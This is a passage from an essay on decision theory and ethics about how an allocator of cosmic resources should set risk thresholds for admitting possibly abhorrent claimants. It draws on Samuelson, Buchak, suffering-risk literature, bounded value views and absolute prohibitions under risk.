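In the first row, the allocator accepts a 63% chance of losing everything because *D* is zero, which makes ruin no worse than never having handed out any shares. It still has to limit the number of claimants, because with 10,000 the expected total would be about 0.45*B*, less than if it included only one.

In the formula, the best number of claimants to include does not depend on how many apply, so it is a cap. With *D* at 400*B*, the allocator includes 600 claimants whether a thousand or a billion apply, which is 60% of a thousand but only 0.00006% of a billion. With a billion applicants, the allocator refuses nearly everyone, although no claimant is more dangerous than when a thousand apply.

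The formula takes account of only the next claimant, and in other problems looking just one step ahead can be a mistake. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on deciding when to end a sequence of choices, gives an example where the reward is 1 for stopping at once, 0 for stopping one stage later and 2 for stopping two stages later. Someone who looks one stage ahead stops at once and misses the 2. The chapter proves that looking one stage ahead is enough in a problem with a last stage if, once the rule calls for stopping, it would also call for stopping at every later stage. The allocator's problem with equal claimants meets this condition because the threshold only falls and *p* stays the same. Looking one claimant ahead is also enough with an endless queue, because the expected total only gets worse beyond the cap.

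When claimants differ in risk, their order matters. Suppose *D* is zero and the first claimant has a 50% chance of being abhorrent, followed by a hundred claimants with a 0.1% chance each. With *S* at zero, an allocator using the formula would include the first claimant. Including the other hundred as well would give an expected total of about 46*B*, compared with 90*B* for including only those hundred. *S* should therefore include the gains the allocator can still expect from other claimants, and the allocator should take the safest claimants first.

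The cap is higher when safer claimants are available. If the claimants' probabilities of being abhorrent are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and *D* is zero, the best number to include is about the square root of the number applying. That is a thousand out of a million (0.1%), or a million out of a trillion (0.0001%). If the allocator can never bring any claimant's probability below 1 in 100,000, because the argument for each one might be flawed, it should never include more than 100,000.

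The threshold stops falling if an abhorrent claimant can ruin only a limited number of others. If it could destroy only its ten nearest neighbours, for example, only their gains would be at stake, and the threshold would be much the same for the ten-thousandth claimant as for the hundredth. Distance would eventually impose such a limit, once groups of galaxies have lost contact with each other.

### A limit on total risk

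An allocator might instead keep total risk under a fixed limit *d*, without weighing losses against gains. The risk ceiling for each inclusion is then *d*/*N*, regardless of how the harms combine.

In the one-disaster model, a 1% limit allows ten claimants if *p* is 0.1%. An allocator that maximised its expected total would also stop at ten if *D* were 990*B*. If better screening cuts *p* to 0.01%, the same limit allows a hundred claimants, but stopping there maximises the expected total only if *D* is 9,900*B*. In general, a limit of *d* maximises the expected total when *D* is (1 − *d*) × *B*/*p*.

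A fixed limit on total risk therefore does not match any fixed view of how bad the disaster would be. As claimants become safer, the disaster has to be worse to justify the same limit.

### Applicants who can try more than once

Viviano and colleagues find another reason to tighten a standard as numbers grow, based on how applicants behave. In their model, a regulator sets the standard for tests and a drug company decides whether to pay for a trial. If a company tests enough useless drugs, some will look effective by chance. The regulator therefore wants a standard strict enough that a company with only useless drugs would not find a trial worth paying for.

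Suppose a trial of *n* drugs costs *C*, and each positive result is worth *V* to the company. If every drug is useless and each test has a false-positive rate *f*, the company expects to gain *n* × *f* × *V*. The trial does not pay if *f* is at most

*C*/(*n* × *V*).

If the trial costs the same however many drugs it covers, *f* has to be divided by *n*, which is the Bonferroni correction. If the cost grows in proportion to *n*, *f* can stay the same. Real trials lie between these cases. Viviano and colleagues used published data on the costs of clinical trials and found that if 5% is right for one test, the best level is 3.2% for two tests and 2.6% for three, and never falls below 1.4%. A standard correction for independent tests would give 2.5% and 1.7%, and would approach zero as the number of tests grew.

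In the allocator's case, *f* corresponds to the false-pass rate. An abhorrent group might submit its plan a hundred times under different names. If a hundred applications take hardly more resources than one, the false-pass rate needs to be about a hundred times lower to deter the group. If every application takes as many resources as the first, the rate doesn't need to be lowered. The required rate depends on how many applications one applicant can easily make, not on how many unrelated applicants there are.

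### Aversion to risk over the total

The allocator might also be averse to risk in the total itself, so that an extra unit of value adds less utility when the total is already high. Such an allocator will refuse some gambles with positive expected value. Expected utility theory allows this because utility can be any increasing function of total welfare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

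Many people expect such caution to fade over a long series. The economist Paul Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, described offering a colleague a coin-toss bet in which he would either win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses because he would be almost certain to come out ahead. The chance of losing money over the hundred tosses is below 0.5%.

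Samuelson called this a fallacy of large numbers. Over 100 tosses, the chance of a loss shrinks, but the largest possible loss grows to $10,000. Suppose the colleague would refuse the bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. After 99 tosses he would refuse the hundredth, so a series of 100 is worse for him than a series of 99. By the same reasoning, 99 is worse than 98, and so on down to no tosses at all. So an allocator that would refuse a certain kind of claimant at every possible total should also refuse a million of them.

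The theorem depends on the colleague refusing the bet at every level of wealth. Samuelson warned in a footnote that people who would take the bet when richer might reasonably accept a long series of such bets. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) showed that accepting a series like this is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) re-examines the claim for people who become more willing to take a given gamble as they grow richer.

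The effect of numbers on a risk-averse allocator thus depends on the shape of its utility function. One shape takes the number of decisions out of the problem again. Let utility be 1 − e^(−*c* × total), where *c* measures the aversion to risk. An allocator with this function is equally averse to a given gamble at every total. If errors are independent, each inclusion multiplies the expected value of e^(−*c* × total) by its own factor,

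(1 − *q*) × e^(−*cB*) + *q* × e^(*cL*).

The allocator wants the product to be as small as possible, so it includes a claimant whenever that claimant's factor is below 1. With *L* at 1,000*B* and *c* at 0.001/*B*, the threshold is 0.058%, compared with 0.1% for an allocator that is neutral about risk. If *c* is ten times higher, the threshold falls to about one in 2.2 million. In both cases, the threshold is the same for every claimant, however many there are.

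A logarithmic utility function can cap the number of claimants an allocator will include. The logarithm of the total falls without limit as the total approaches zero, so the allocator cannot accept any chance of ending up with nothing. Suppose the civilisation starts with a value of a million *B*, each wrongful inclusion reduces that value by 1,000*B*, and the allocator has to settle its whole list in advance. It will never include more than 999 claimants, because with 1,000 there is some chance, however small, that all are wrongful inclusions and nothing is left. Samuelson makes a similar point about someone at the edge of subsistence, who would refuse favourable bets however many were offered.

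Other theories of risk aversion make sense of what Samuelson's colleague said. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets people give the chance of doing well less weight than its probability. One version squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome, which is equivalent to valuing a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent tries. A single toss is then worth −$25, but any series of three or more tosses is worth taking, and a hundred tosses are worth over $4,000.

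Thoma argues that this success undermines the theory. Nearly every risky choice a person makes belongs to a long series of them. As the series grows, the risk-weighted value per gamble approaches the expected utility, so people who evaluate the whole series and stick to the best plan will treat small gambles almost as if they cared only about expected utility. They should therefore not refuse the single toss.

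More decisions can therefore loosen the allocator's standard. With *L* at 1,000*B*, squaring the probabilities gives a threshold of about 0.05% for a single claimant, half the usual figure. For a plan that covers about 30,000 equally risky and independent claimants, the threshold is about 0.09%, approaching 0.1% as the number of claimants grows.

But an allocator can rely on this only if its successors will stick to the plan. If it expects them to judge each claimant separately and refuse, it can't count on a long series and should refuse too. Thoma notes that this reasoning backwards from the last decision may fail when nobody knows which decision will be the last.

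The convergence can also be slow. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101 people. Someone whose utility is the square root of the number cured prefers the gamble only when facing the choice more than 2,540 times. With a logarithmic utility function, the threshold is about 5,060 times.

Wilkinson's further objection matters more to the allocator. Some stakes are high enough that a risk-averse agent will still refuse a gamble with the higher expected value, however many other decisions there are. Deciding whether to start a war may be one example, and giving a galaxy to a claimant that might fill it with torment could be another. The long-run argument therefore applies better to many modest shares than to a few enormous ones.

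### A cosmos of fixed size

Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. That would have divided one risk into small parts, whereas a hundred full-sized bets would have added new risks. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures doubles its largest possible loss, but if it also doubles its number of owners, each owner's risk falls.

Dividing a fixed cosmos works like the smaller bets. The number of reachable galaxies is finite, so once the allocator has allocated them all, it can admit more claimants only by making the shares smaller. Let *G* be the value of the whole cosmos in acceptable hands and *H* the harm if it were all in abhorrent hands. Suppose *N* claimants each hold 1/*N* of it and each have the same probability *p* of being abhorrent.

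If harm is proportional to the share, each abhorrent claimant does harm of *H*/*N*, so expected harm is *N* × *p* × *H*/*N* = *pH*, whatever the value of *N*. Gains shrink with the share as well, so the threshold is *G*/(*G* + *H*) for any number of claimants. If *p* is 0.1%, on average a thousandth of the cosmos goes to abhorrent claimants, whether there is one claimant or 20 billion.

More claimants do change the spread of outcomes. A single claimant has a 0.1% chance of turning the whole cosmos to abhorrent ends. With 10,000 independent claimants, some of the cosmos will almost certainly be put to abhorrent ends, but usually only between 0.04% and 0.16% of it. A risk-averse allocator should prefer this narrower spread. If it has the exponential utility function above, with *H* at 1,000*G* and *c* at 0.001/*G*, its threshold rises from 0.058% for one claimant to 0.095% for ten and 0.099%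 for a hundred.

The result changes if a small share is enough to do the worst harm. If every abhorrent claimant does harm *H* regardless of its share, and these harms add up, expected harm is *N* × *p* × *H*. The gains still total at most *G*. The threshold becomes

*G*/(*G* + *N* × *H*),

which falls almost in proportion to *N*. With *H* at 1,000*G*, it is 0.1% for one claimant, one in a million for a thousand claimants and one in a billion for a million. If the worst harm can happen only once, expected harm is *H* times the total risk, so it levels off at *H*.

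In an intermediate case, harm is proportional to the square root of the share, so dividing the cosmos among a million claimants multiplies expected harm by a thousand. But if harm grows with the square of the share, perhaps because only a large power could conquer its neighbours, the same division reduces expected harm to a millionth of what it was.

Forethought warns that if groups spend even a small fraction of resources on carrying out threats, most of the value of the future could be lost. This could be true even if harm were proportional to resources, as long as each unit could do enough harm. In that case *H* is very large and the threshold very strict, but the number of claimants still makes no difference. That number matters only if the harm from a claimant does not shrink in proportion to its share. Whether a star system would allow nearly as much harm as a galaxy depends on what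 the worst uses of resources are like.

The gains may not shrink in proportion to the share either. If an acceptable claimant gets nearly everything it wants from one galaxy, as those with common-sense values do in Forethought's example, it loses little when its share is smaller. If harm is proportional to the share, the threshold then loosens as shares get smaller.

These thresholds also assume that a refused share stays unused. If it would go to another claimant instead, the allocator has to compare the two and may have reason to prefer the safer one, even when both are under the threshold.

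### Shared and independent errors

The table gives the highest acceptable probability that a claimant is abhorrent under each way of combining losses, when *N* claimants are included. The last column shows which kind of error does less damage, assuming each claimant's probability stays the same.

| How losses combine | Threshold as *N* grows | Less damaging errors |
|---|---|---|
| Losses add up | Constant at *B*/(*B* + *L*) | No difference |
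| One disaster ruins everything | Falls as 1/(*N* + *D*/*B*) | Shared |
| Total risk must stay under *d* | Falls as *d*/*N* | Shared |
| Exponential aversion to risk over an additive total | Constant if errors are independent, falls exponentially if they are fully shared | Independent |
| Risk-weighted theory with squared probabilities | Rises towards *B*/(*B* + *L*) if errors are independent | Independent |
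| Fixed cosmos, harm proportional to share | Constant at *G*/(*G* + *H*) | No difference |
| Fixed cosmos, any share does harm *H* | Falls roughly as 1/*N* | No difference if harms add up, shared if the worst can happen only once |

The formulas for one disaster and for a limit on total risk assume independent errors, and fully shared errors can lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose *p* is 0.1% and *D* is 1,000*B*, so that an allocator with independent errors should include nobody. If the errors are fully shared, the first inclusion carries all the risk and each later one adds a gain without adding risk. The allocator should then include either everyone or no one, and including everyone is better with two or more claimants.

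The opposite happens under exponential risk aversion. Ten claimants with fully shared errors amount to a single gamble ten times as large. With *L* at 1,000*B* and *c* at 0.001/*B*, the threshold falls from 0.058% for one claimant to about one in 2.2 million for ten. Adding claimants who all depend on one test makes this allocator far stricter, but adding independent claimants would not change its threshold.

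An allocator that fears a single ruinous mistake therefore has reason to judge everyone by one test, while one that fears a very large total of harm has reason to use many different tests. An allocator that does not know which loss it faces can keep the common test and add a separate check on each claimant. These checks make each admitted claimant less likely to be abhorrent, and make it less likely that a flaw in the common test will admit thousands of abhorrent claimants.

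## How much harm one wrongful inclusion could do

The loss from a wrongful inclusion, *L*, has so far been an assumed figure, such as a thousand times the benefit *B* of including an acceptable claimant. Its real size depends on what an abhorrent claimant could do with a share, and on how much that harm matters compared with the good that other claimants do.

### Risks of astronomical suffering

People who write about very bad futures often use the term *suffering risks*, or *s-risks*. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, 2016) defines them as risks of events that would cause cosmically significant amounts of suffering. Significance here is relative to the expected future suffering that people's actions could affect. *Why s-risks are the worst existential risks* instead uses a fixed standard of severe involuntary suffering that exceeds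 all the suffering on Earth so far.

A galaxy would give an abhorrent claimant more than enough resources to exceed the fixed standard. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, counts 10²² stars within reach, or roughly 500 billion per galaxy, and all of Earth's suffering has happened around one star. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, adds that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured more could run far more minds on computers than biology could support, though nobody has shown that computers can support minds that suffer. Even without such minds, a claimant could exceed Earth's total by stocking thousands of planets with miserable animals.

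But astronomical suffering need not outweigh everything else. By Althaus and Gloor's definition, an event that created 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones would be an s-risk, even though happy beings would outnumber unhappy ones ten billion to one. They do not count it as an existential risk, which usually means a risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The claim that one wrongful inclusion could cause astronomical suffering is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that it would ruin the future as a whole.

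### What an included group could do

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) distinguishes between suffering that agents cause deliberately, suffering that is a by-product of otherwise desirable activities, and suffering that arises in nature.

The most obvious danger is deliberate cruelty within a group's own territory. The Center for Reducing Suffering points to narcissism, psychopathy and sadism in powerful people, with Hitler and Stalin as examples. Most of Tomasik's scenarios involve suffering as a by-product of other aims. Scientists might simulate evolution on many planets, including vast numbers of animals that die painfully soon after birth. Settlers might spread wildlife to new worlds, or rely on computer programs that suffer as they work. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites factory farming as a smaller precedent for this kind of harm.

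A claimant counts as abhorrent because of what it would do with its share, so kind people who would fill a galaxy with suffering wildlife could count as abhorrent too. A screen for cruelty would not exclude them. The allocator would also have to decide whether a short, painful animal life is a grave harm, which many of these people would deny.

Tomasik estimates about a 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents, not counting happiness. Althaus and Gloor expect more happiness than suffering, plausibly by a good margin, if extremes of each count equally, but they think estimates of a million to one are far too high. The two positions are compatible because a larger population can contain both more happiness and more suffering.

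Harm can also spread beyond a share. Tomasik notes that small capsules that seed life would be easier to send out than probes that relieve suffering, so a group could affect planets outside its share. Althaus and Gloor mention the remote possibility that a powerful AI system with no concern for suffering could create new universes, if physics allowed it. In that case, the size of its share would not limit the harm. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* accepts that s-risks belong in any strategic discussion of the cosmic future, but rejects Phil Torres's Hobbesian picture of that future as largely flawed.

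A group can do harm by threatening what other people care about. In Forethought's essay on moral trade, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. They add that threatening to cause harm usually gives more leverage, for the same resources, than threatening to withhold something good.

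Suppose that groups spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats. If bads and goods weigh equally, the future loses only two percentage points of its value. If bads weigh a hundred times as much as goods, the future is worse than nothing, because the good done with the other 99% of resources cannot make up for the harm. If bads weigh 10,000 times as much, even a 1% chance of this spending brings the expected value of the future to just below zero.

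Threats that nobody carries out also do damage, because groups that refuse to make threats may lose most of their resources to groups that do. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented this. They also say they have not studied threats closely and that very little has been published about them, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. An allocator would therefore have hardly any evidence for estimating this risk.

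### When one disaster outweighs everything else

On a *linear* view, value grows in proportion to the resources devoted to it, so a galaxy of torment cancels a fixed number of good galaxies. Allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right, MacAskill personally estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. If an abhorrent claimant made the worst use of its share and an acceptable one made the best, including a claimant would do more good than harm in expectation only if the chance that it was abhorrent fell below a threshold of between 9% and 20%.

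But few claimants would make the best use of resources, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to be far better than almost all others. If a typical acceptable claimant achieves 1% of what is possible and bads get ten times the weight of goods, *L* is a thousand times *B* after all. A group that aimed at torment might get close to the worst use, while one that caused suffering by accident would probably fall far short.

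Linear views can seem fanatical because they favour a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, over a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system. One way to avoid this is to hold that value is *bounded above*, meaning that no possible world could exceed some fixed amount of value. Value is *bounded below* if there is a limit to how bad a world can be.

Anyone who accepts a bound must also decide how to combine goods and bads. Weighing them *separately* means applying the bound to the total of goods and to the total of bads, then adding the results. Weighing them *jointly* means subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the bound.

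Suppose that one star system of happy people achieves half of the greatest possible value, that each further system achieves half of what remains, and that bads subtract value in the same way. If goods and bads are weighed separately, a civilisation that filled every reachable star system with happiness, except for one full of torment, would achieve only about half the possible value. A whole galaxy of torment would cancel almost all the value.

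Later claimants also have little left to add. If the allocator hands out one star system at a time and has made no mistakes so far, the threshold is 50% for the first claimant, about 0.1% for the eleventh and one in a million for the twenty-first.

If there is a limit to how much good the future can contain but no limit to how much harm, each additional star system of torment does as much harm as the one before. A galaxy of torment then does about 250 billion times as much harm as the best possible future does good. Even for the first claimant, handing over a galaxy is justified only if the chance that they would fill it with torment is no higher than about four in a trillion.

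| View of value | Effect of one galaxy of torment among billions of good ones |
|---|---|
| Linear, bads weigh ten times as much | Cancels ten of the best galaxies |
| Bounded above and below, weighed separately | Cancels nearly all the good, but a second such galaxy adds almost no harm |
| Bounded above only, weighed separately | Outweighs any possible amount of good, and a second such galaxy doubles the harm |
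| Bounded above, weighed jointly | Almost none, as long as goods far outweigh bads overall |

Under joint weighing, a wrongful inclusion does much less harm, but the view has an odd result. If a million galaxies of bads exactly cancel many million galaxies of goods, the future is no better than extinction, yet adding a utopia around a single star makes it a mostly great future. An allocator with this view has little to fear from scattered errors, but a shared error could tip the balance and do a lot of harm.

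Moorhouse and MacAskill think the least implausible bounded views may be those that weigh goods and bads separately and have no meaningful lower bound. On those views, one disaster outweighs everything else. They also point out that bounding the value of the whole universe changes little in practice. If the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, our successors can make only a tiny difference to the total, and a bounded view is almost linear over tiny differences.

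An allocator that does not know which view is right could average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three views that they treat as equally likely. On all three, extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. The worst feasible future has a value of −1 on two of the views and −10,000 on the third, which is bounded above but not below. Its average value is −3,334, so an allocator deciding whether to hand over the whole cosmos would have a threshold of 0.03%. Even if the allocator gave the third view a probability of only 1%, the threshold would be about 1%, compared with 50% if it ruled that view out.

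These figures depend on a scale that Moorhouse and MacAskill call arbitrary. They compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one that has a 70% chance of a near-best future and a 10% chance of dystopia. With extinction fixed at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction. When they compare the views in pairs instead, the ambitious plan is much better than the cautious one. Until someone settles how to compare moral views, equally careful allocators could arrive at ratios of *L* to *B* that differ by many orders of magnitude.

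### A threshold of one in a million

If *L* is a million times *B*, a claimant considered alone should be included only if its probability of being abhorrent is below about one in a million. It would be very hard to show that any claimant meets this threshold. In the earlier example of a possibly flawed safety argument, the probability could not fall below about one in 100,000. Including a claimant at that level would be worth about −9*B* on average, so the allocator should refuse even if nobody else ever applies. Very high stakes can therefore lead to near-universal exclusion even when errors don't accumulate over many decisions.

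The risks from the different ways a single claimant could cause harm also add up. Althaus and Gloor warn that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. A claimant with twenty independent ways of causing disaster, each with a one in ten million chance, poses a total risk of about two in a million, which is too high. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* concludes that nobody can ever make dystopia unlikely enough for settling space to be safe.

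Tomasik nevertheless advises people who want to reduce suffering to let others settle space in return for stronger safeguards, because trying to stop them would have very little chance of success. Also, if Earth doesn't settle space, aliens who would cause more suffering might. One of Tomasik's calculations assumes that settlers from Earth would cause half as much suffering as aliens if humane values kept guiding them, and as much as aliens if not, with a 50% chance of each. Earth's settlers would then cause 75% as much suffering as aliens on average, so settling would reduce suffering only if the chance of aliens coming otherwise was above 75%.

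*B* may be enormous too. Suppose *L* is a million times the benefit of including an ordinary acceptable claimant, but one acceptable claimant in a thousand would put its share to a use 10,000 times better. The average benefit is then about 11 times the ordinary benefit, and the threshold rises to about 11 in a million. If the rare use were a billion times better, the threshold would be about 50%.

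An allocator that takes tiny chances of astronomical harm seriously should also consider tiny chances of astronomical good, which it loses by refusing everyone. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, considers the risks of suffering and of lost value together, partly because measures against one may increase the other. The argument about lost good fails if value has an upper limit but no lower limit, because then only harm can grow indefinitely.

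### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

It may seem absurd to refuse a claimant over a one-in-a-million doubt. Philosophers have considered accepting such conclusions, limiting how much value any outcome can have, and ignoring very small probabilities.

The case for accepting them proceeds in small steps. Losing one galaxy for certain seems better than a 99.9% chance of a loss ten times as bad. That in turn seems better than a slightly lower chance of a loss a hundred times as bad, and so on. After 50,000 steps, the probability has fallen to about 2 × 10⁻²² and the loss has grown by a factor of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. If each option is better than the next, losing the galaxy for certain is better than facing that tiny chance of the far larger loss.

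Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2023) use a chain of this kind, for gains, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* to show that every theory has one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough gain. A timid theory recommends passing up any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third kind of theory allows one option to be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

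Wilkinson (2022) defends the reckless answer in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. He argues that people who reject it must, among other things, let their choices depend on distant events they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2023), Jeffrey Sanford Russell replies that the general principles behind two of the main arguments for fanaticism are inconsistent with fanaticism. The arguments can work if restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but Russell expects some people to find that restriction unappealing.

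Physical limits may end the chain early for an allocator. If harm is proportional to resources, a loss that starts at one galaxy can grow tenfold only ten times before it reaches the limit of 20 billion galaxies, and its probability is still 99% at that point. Larger losses would require ever more intense suffering, or more resources than the standard model of cosmology allows. An allocator that assigns even a small probability to either possibility still faces the problem.

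Bounding value helps only if there is a lower bound. An upper bound alone makes the allocator stricter, because it limits *B* and leaves *L* free to grow. A lower bound would stop the threshold from falling below a certain level, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find any meaningful lower bound implausible, since one can always make a dystopia worse by making it bigger. If the world were already close to the lower bound, adding a vast amount of torment for the sake of a small good would count as an improvement. An allocator that feared it had already admitted many abhorrent claimants could then admit more with little concern.

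### Ignoring small risks a billion times

The remaining option is to treat any probability below some cut-off as zero. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) traces the idea to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Part of its appeal is that it explains why nobody should hand a wallet to a stranger who promises an astronomical reward in return.

Suppose the allocator ignores risks below one in a million and makes a billion inclusions, each with a one in ten million chance of being wrongful. It ignores the risk every time, yet it should expect a hundred wrongful inclusions. If errors are independent, the chance of having none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

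Whether this is a mistake depends on how much harm a disaster does. If losses add up and *L* is a million times *B*, the hundred disasters lose 100 million *B* and the inclusions gain a billion *B*, so the allocator was right to go ahead. If *L* is a billion times *B*, the disasters lose 100 billion *B*, a hundred times the gains. The rule gives the same answer in both cases because it doesn't take *L* into account. If a single disaster would ruin everything, ruin is practically certain.

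One of Barrington's objections is that the answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. He imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who have an absolute duty not to kill civilians and who ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. Each wants to test a missile with a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 civilians in it, so he must not fire. If Doris's malfunctions, it will hit either a building with 99 civilians or one with 101, with a 0.2% chance of each, so she ignores both possibilities and fires. With enough buildings, she could ignore a malfunction of any probability. Similarly, an allocator could refuse a claimant that might cause disaster in one way, yet admit an equally dangerous claimant that might cause it in several ways, each too unlikely to count.

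Lowering the cut-off when there are more possibilities does not solve the problem. Barrington's third commander, Morris, has a missile whose risk of malfunction is just under 0.3%, so he is permitted to fire it. Suppose he will also win one of a thousand prizes if the missile works. Each prize has a probability of about 0.1%, so at the original cut-off Morris would ignore every possible outcome. If he lowers the cut-off far enough to count the prizes, he must also count the malfunction, so the offer of a prize makes the test forbidden.

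Ignoring a risk also makes precautions against it seem worthless. Barrington points out that someone who treats a possibility as having zero probability will refuse even a very favourable bet on it. An allocator who ignored small risks would see no point in a cheap alarm that helps only if a claimant turns out to be abhorrent. It would also have no reason to prefer a claimant with a one-in-a-billion risk to one whose risk was 900 times higher but still under the cut-off.

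Barrington's own suggestion is to look at the total probability that an act will violate a duty, however many ways that could happen. One rules out acts for which this probability is too high and chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value. Boris and Doris then get the same answer, and safer options still count as better. This is the best reply to the charge about dividing possibilities, but the result now depends on what counts as one act. If each inclusion is a separate act, a billion of them can still pass one by one. If the whole policy is a single act, the allocator needs a limit on total risk. With a limit of 1%, each of the billion inclusions could have a risk of at most one in 100 billion, so the allocator would have to estimate probabilities far smaller than those it had hoped to ignore.

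## Whether a limit on total risk forbids whole practices

An allocator with a limit on total risk can find each claimant safe enough and still break the limit by including them all. A similar puzzle arises for moral theories with *absolute prohibitions*, which rule out some kind of act, such as punishing the innocent, however much good it would do. Judges are never quite certain that a defendant is guilty, so such a theory also has to cover acts that might break the prohibition.

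Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply an absolute prohibition to risky acts. If the prohibition covers any act with the slightest chance of breaking it, hardly anything is permissible. Someone with an absolute duty to keep promises, for example, could never rule out that an act would break a promise they had forgotten. If the prohibition covers only acts that are certain to break it, it almost never applies. The third way is to set a limit between these extremes, so that an act is wrong whatever its benefits if its chance of breaking the prohibition is above the limit, but sufficient benefits can justify it if the chance is lower.

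### Two permitted acts and a forbidden pair

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) objected to such limits with a story about two skiers, which Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. The only way to save either group is to shoot the skier above it. The theory requires killing a murderer to save his victims, but absolutely forbids killing an innocent person, even one who is about to cause ten deaths by accident. Nobody can tell whether the skiers know what they are doing.

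Suppose the limit is 10%, and each skier independently has a 9% chance of being innocent. Shooting the first skier is then permissible, and so is shooting the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is about 17%, so shooting both is wrong. Jackson and Smith also imagine a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet. That shot breaks the limit, although two separate shots with the same result would each stay within it.

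A limit of this kind conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is right whether or not a person also does the other, doing both should be right too. The words "whether or not" exclude acts that interfere with each other. For example, cutting either of two wires might make a bomb safe, while cutting both would set it off. Shooting one skier doesn't interfere with shooting the other in this way, since it has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

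A limit on total risk can rule out including two claimants together even if they don't interfere with each other. If each has an independent 0.9% chance of being abhorrent, an allocator with a 1% limit may include either of them but not both, because the chance that at least one is abhorrent is about 1.8%.

It is also possible for each of two acts to be misguided when doing both is best. Huemer imagines a donor who thinks that a great work of art outweighs any amount of modest improvement in poor people's lives, as long as the chance of producing one is above some limit. Two struggling artists each need $10,000, and each has a chance just below the limit, but the chance that at least one succeeds is above it. On the donor's view, neither gift alone is worth making, but funding both artists is better than giving the $20,000 to the poor. Similarly, an allocator that gave absolute priority to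 the best possible futures might reject two promising claimants when considering each separately but include both when considering them together.

### Criminal punishment under an absolute prohibition

Huemer's main example is the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. If a court may take no risk of punishing an innocent person, it can never punish anybody. If it may take some risk, it will almost certainly punish some innocent people. The people who set up the court know this, and if knowingly punishing one innocent person is always wrong, it seems wrong for them to set up a system that will punish many. Anscombe's view may therefore forbid any meaningful system of criminal justice.

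A defender might say that the limit covers the whole series of trials as well as each trial, so a conviction can be wrong because of the convictions before it. Huemer tests this with a policy that seems extremely cautious: courts convict only if the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit. With a limit of 5%, each defendant would have to be more than 99.995% likely to be guilty. If courts convicted a million people who only just met that standard, about fifty of them would be expected to be innocent, and the chance that none were would be about 2 × 10⁻²². The total risk would pass 5% after about a thousand convictions, so under this limit the policy would be absolutely wrong in any large society.

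Courts could stay within the limit only by raising the standard of proof as trials accumulated. To keep the total risk over a million convictions at 5%, they would have to be about 99.999995% sure of each defendant's guilt. Every jury would also need to know how much risk all the other juries had taken. An allocator that worked through local bodies in distant galaxies would have the same problem. Once those bodies could no longer exchange signals, none could find out how much of the limit the others had used.

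Counting only each jury's own risks leads to a different absurdity. Under a 5% limit, a jury with no earlier convictions could convict at 95% certainty, but one that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need about 99%. Huemer points out that members of one jury might need different standards, depending on which juries they had served on before.

Huemer takes the result as evidence against absolute prohibitions, not as a reason to close the courts. The same argument could count against a limit on total risk for claimants, but only if excluding nearly everyone is as implausible as punishing nobody. That is less clear, because a society without punishment would soon be in serious trouble, while many excluded groups might still live well on what they already had. Even for courts the conclusion is not unthinkable, since one court struck down execution because errors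 were certain.

Patrick Hawley defended absolute prohibitions against Jackson and Smith's objection with a two-step rule, which Lee-Stronach (2018) sets out in *Morality Under Risk*. The agent first eliminates every option whose risk is above the limit, including combinations of acts, and then chooses among the rest, for example by expected utility. In the skier case, this rules out shooting both skiers but allows shooting one or neither.

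Lee-Stronach objects that a limit on total risk can leave no permitted option. He imagines a doctor who has to treat thirty patients, each with an independent 90% chance of responding well to drug A and a 10% chance of responding well to drug B. The wrong drug harms the patient. The doctor may not take more than a 95% risk of harming someone, and may not give any patient the drug more likely to harm them. Giving everyone drug A breaks the first rule, because the chance of harming at least one patient is about 96%. Giving anyone drug B breaks the second. Yet a doctor who cared about the patients would obviously give them all drug A.

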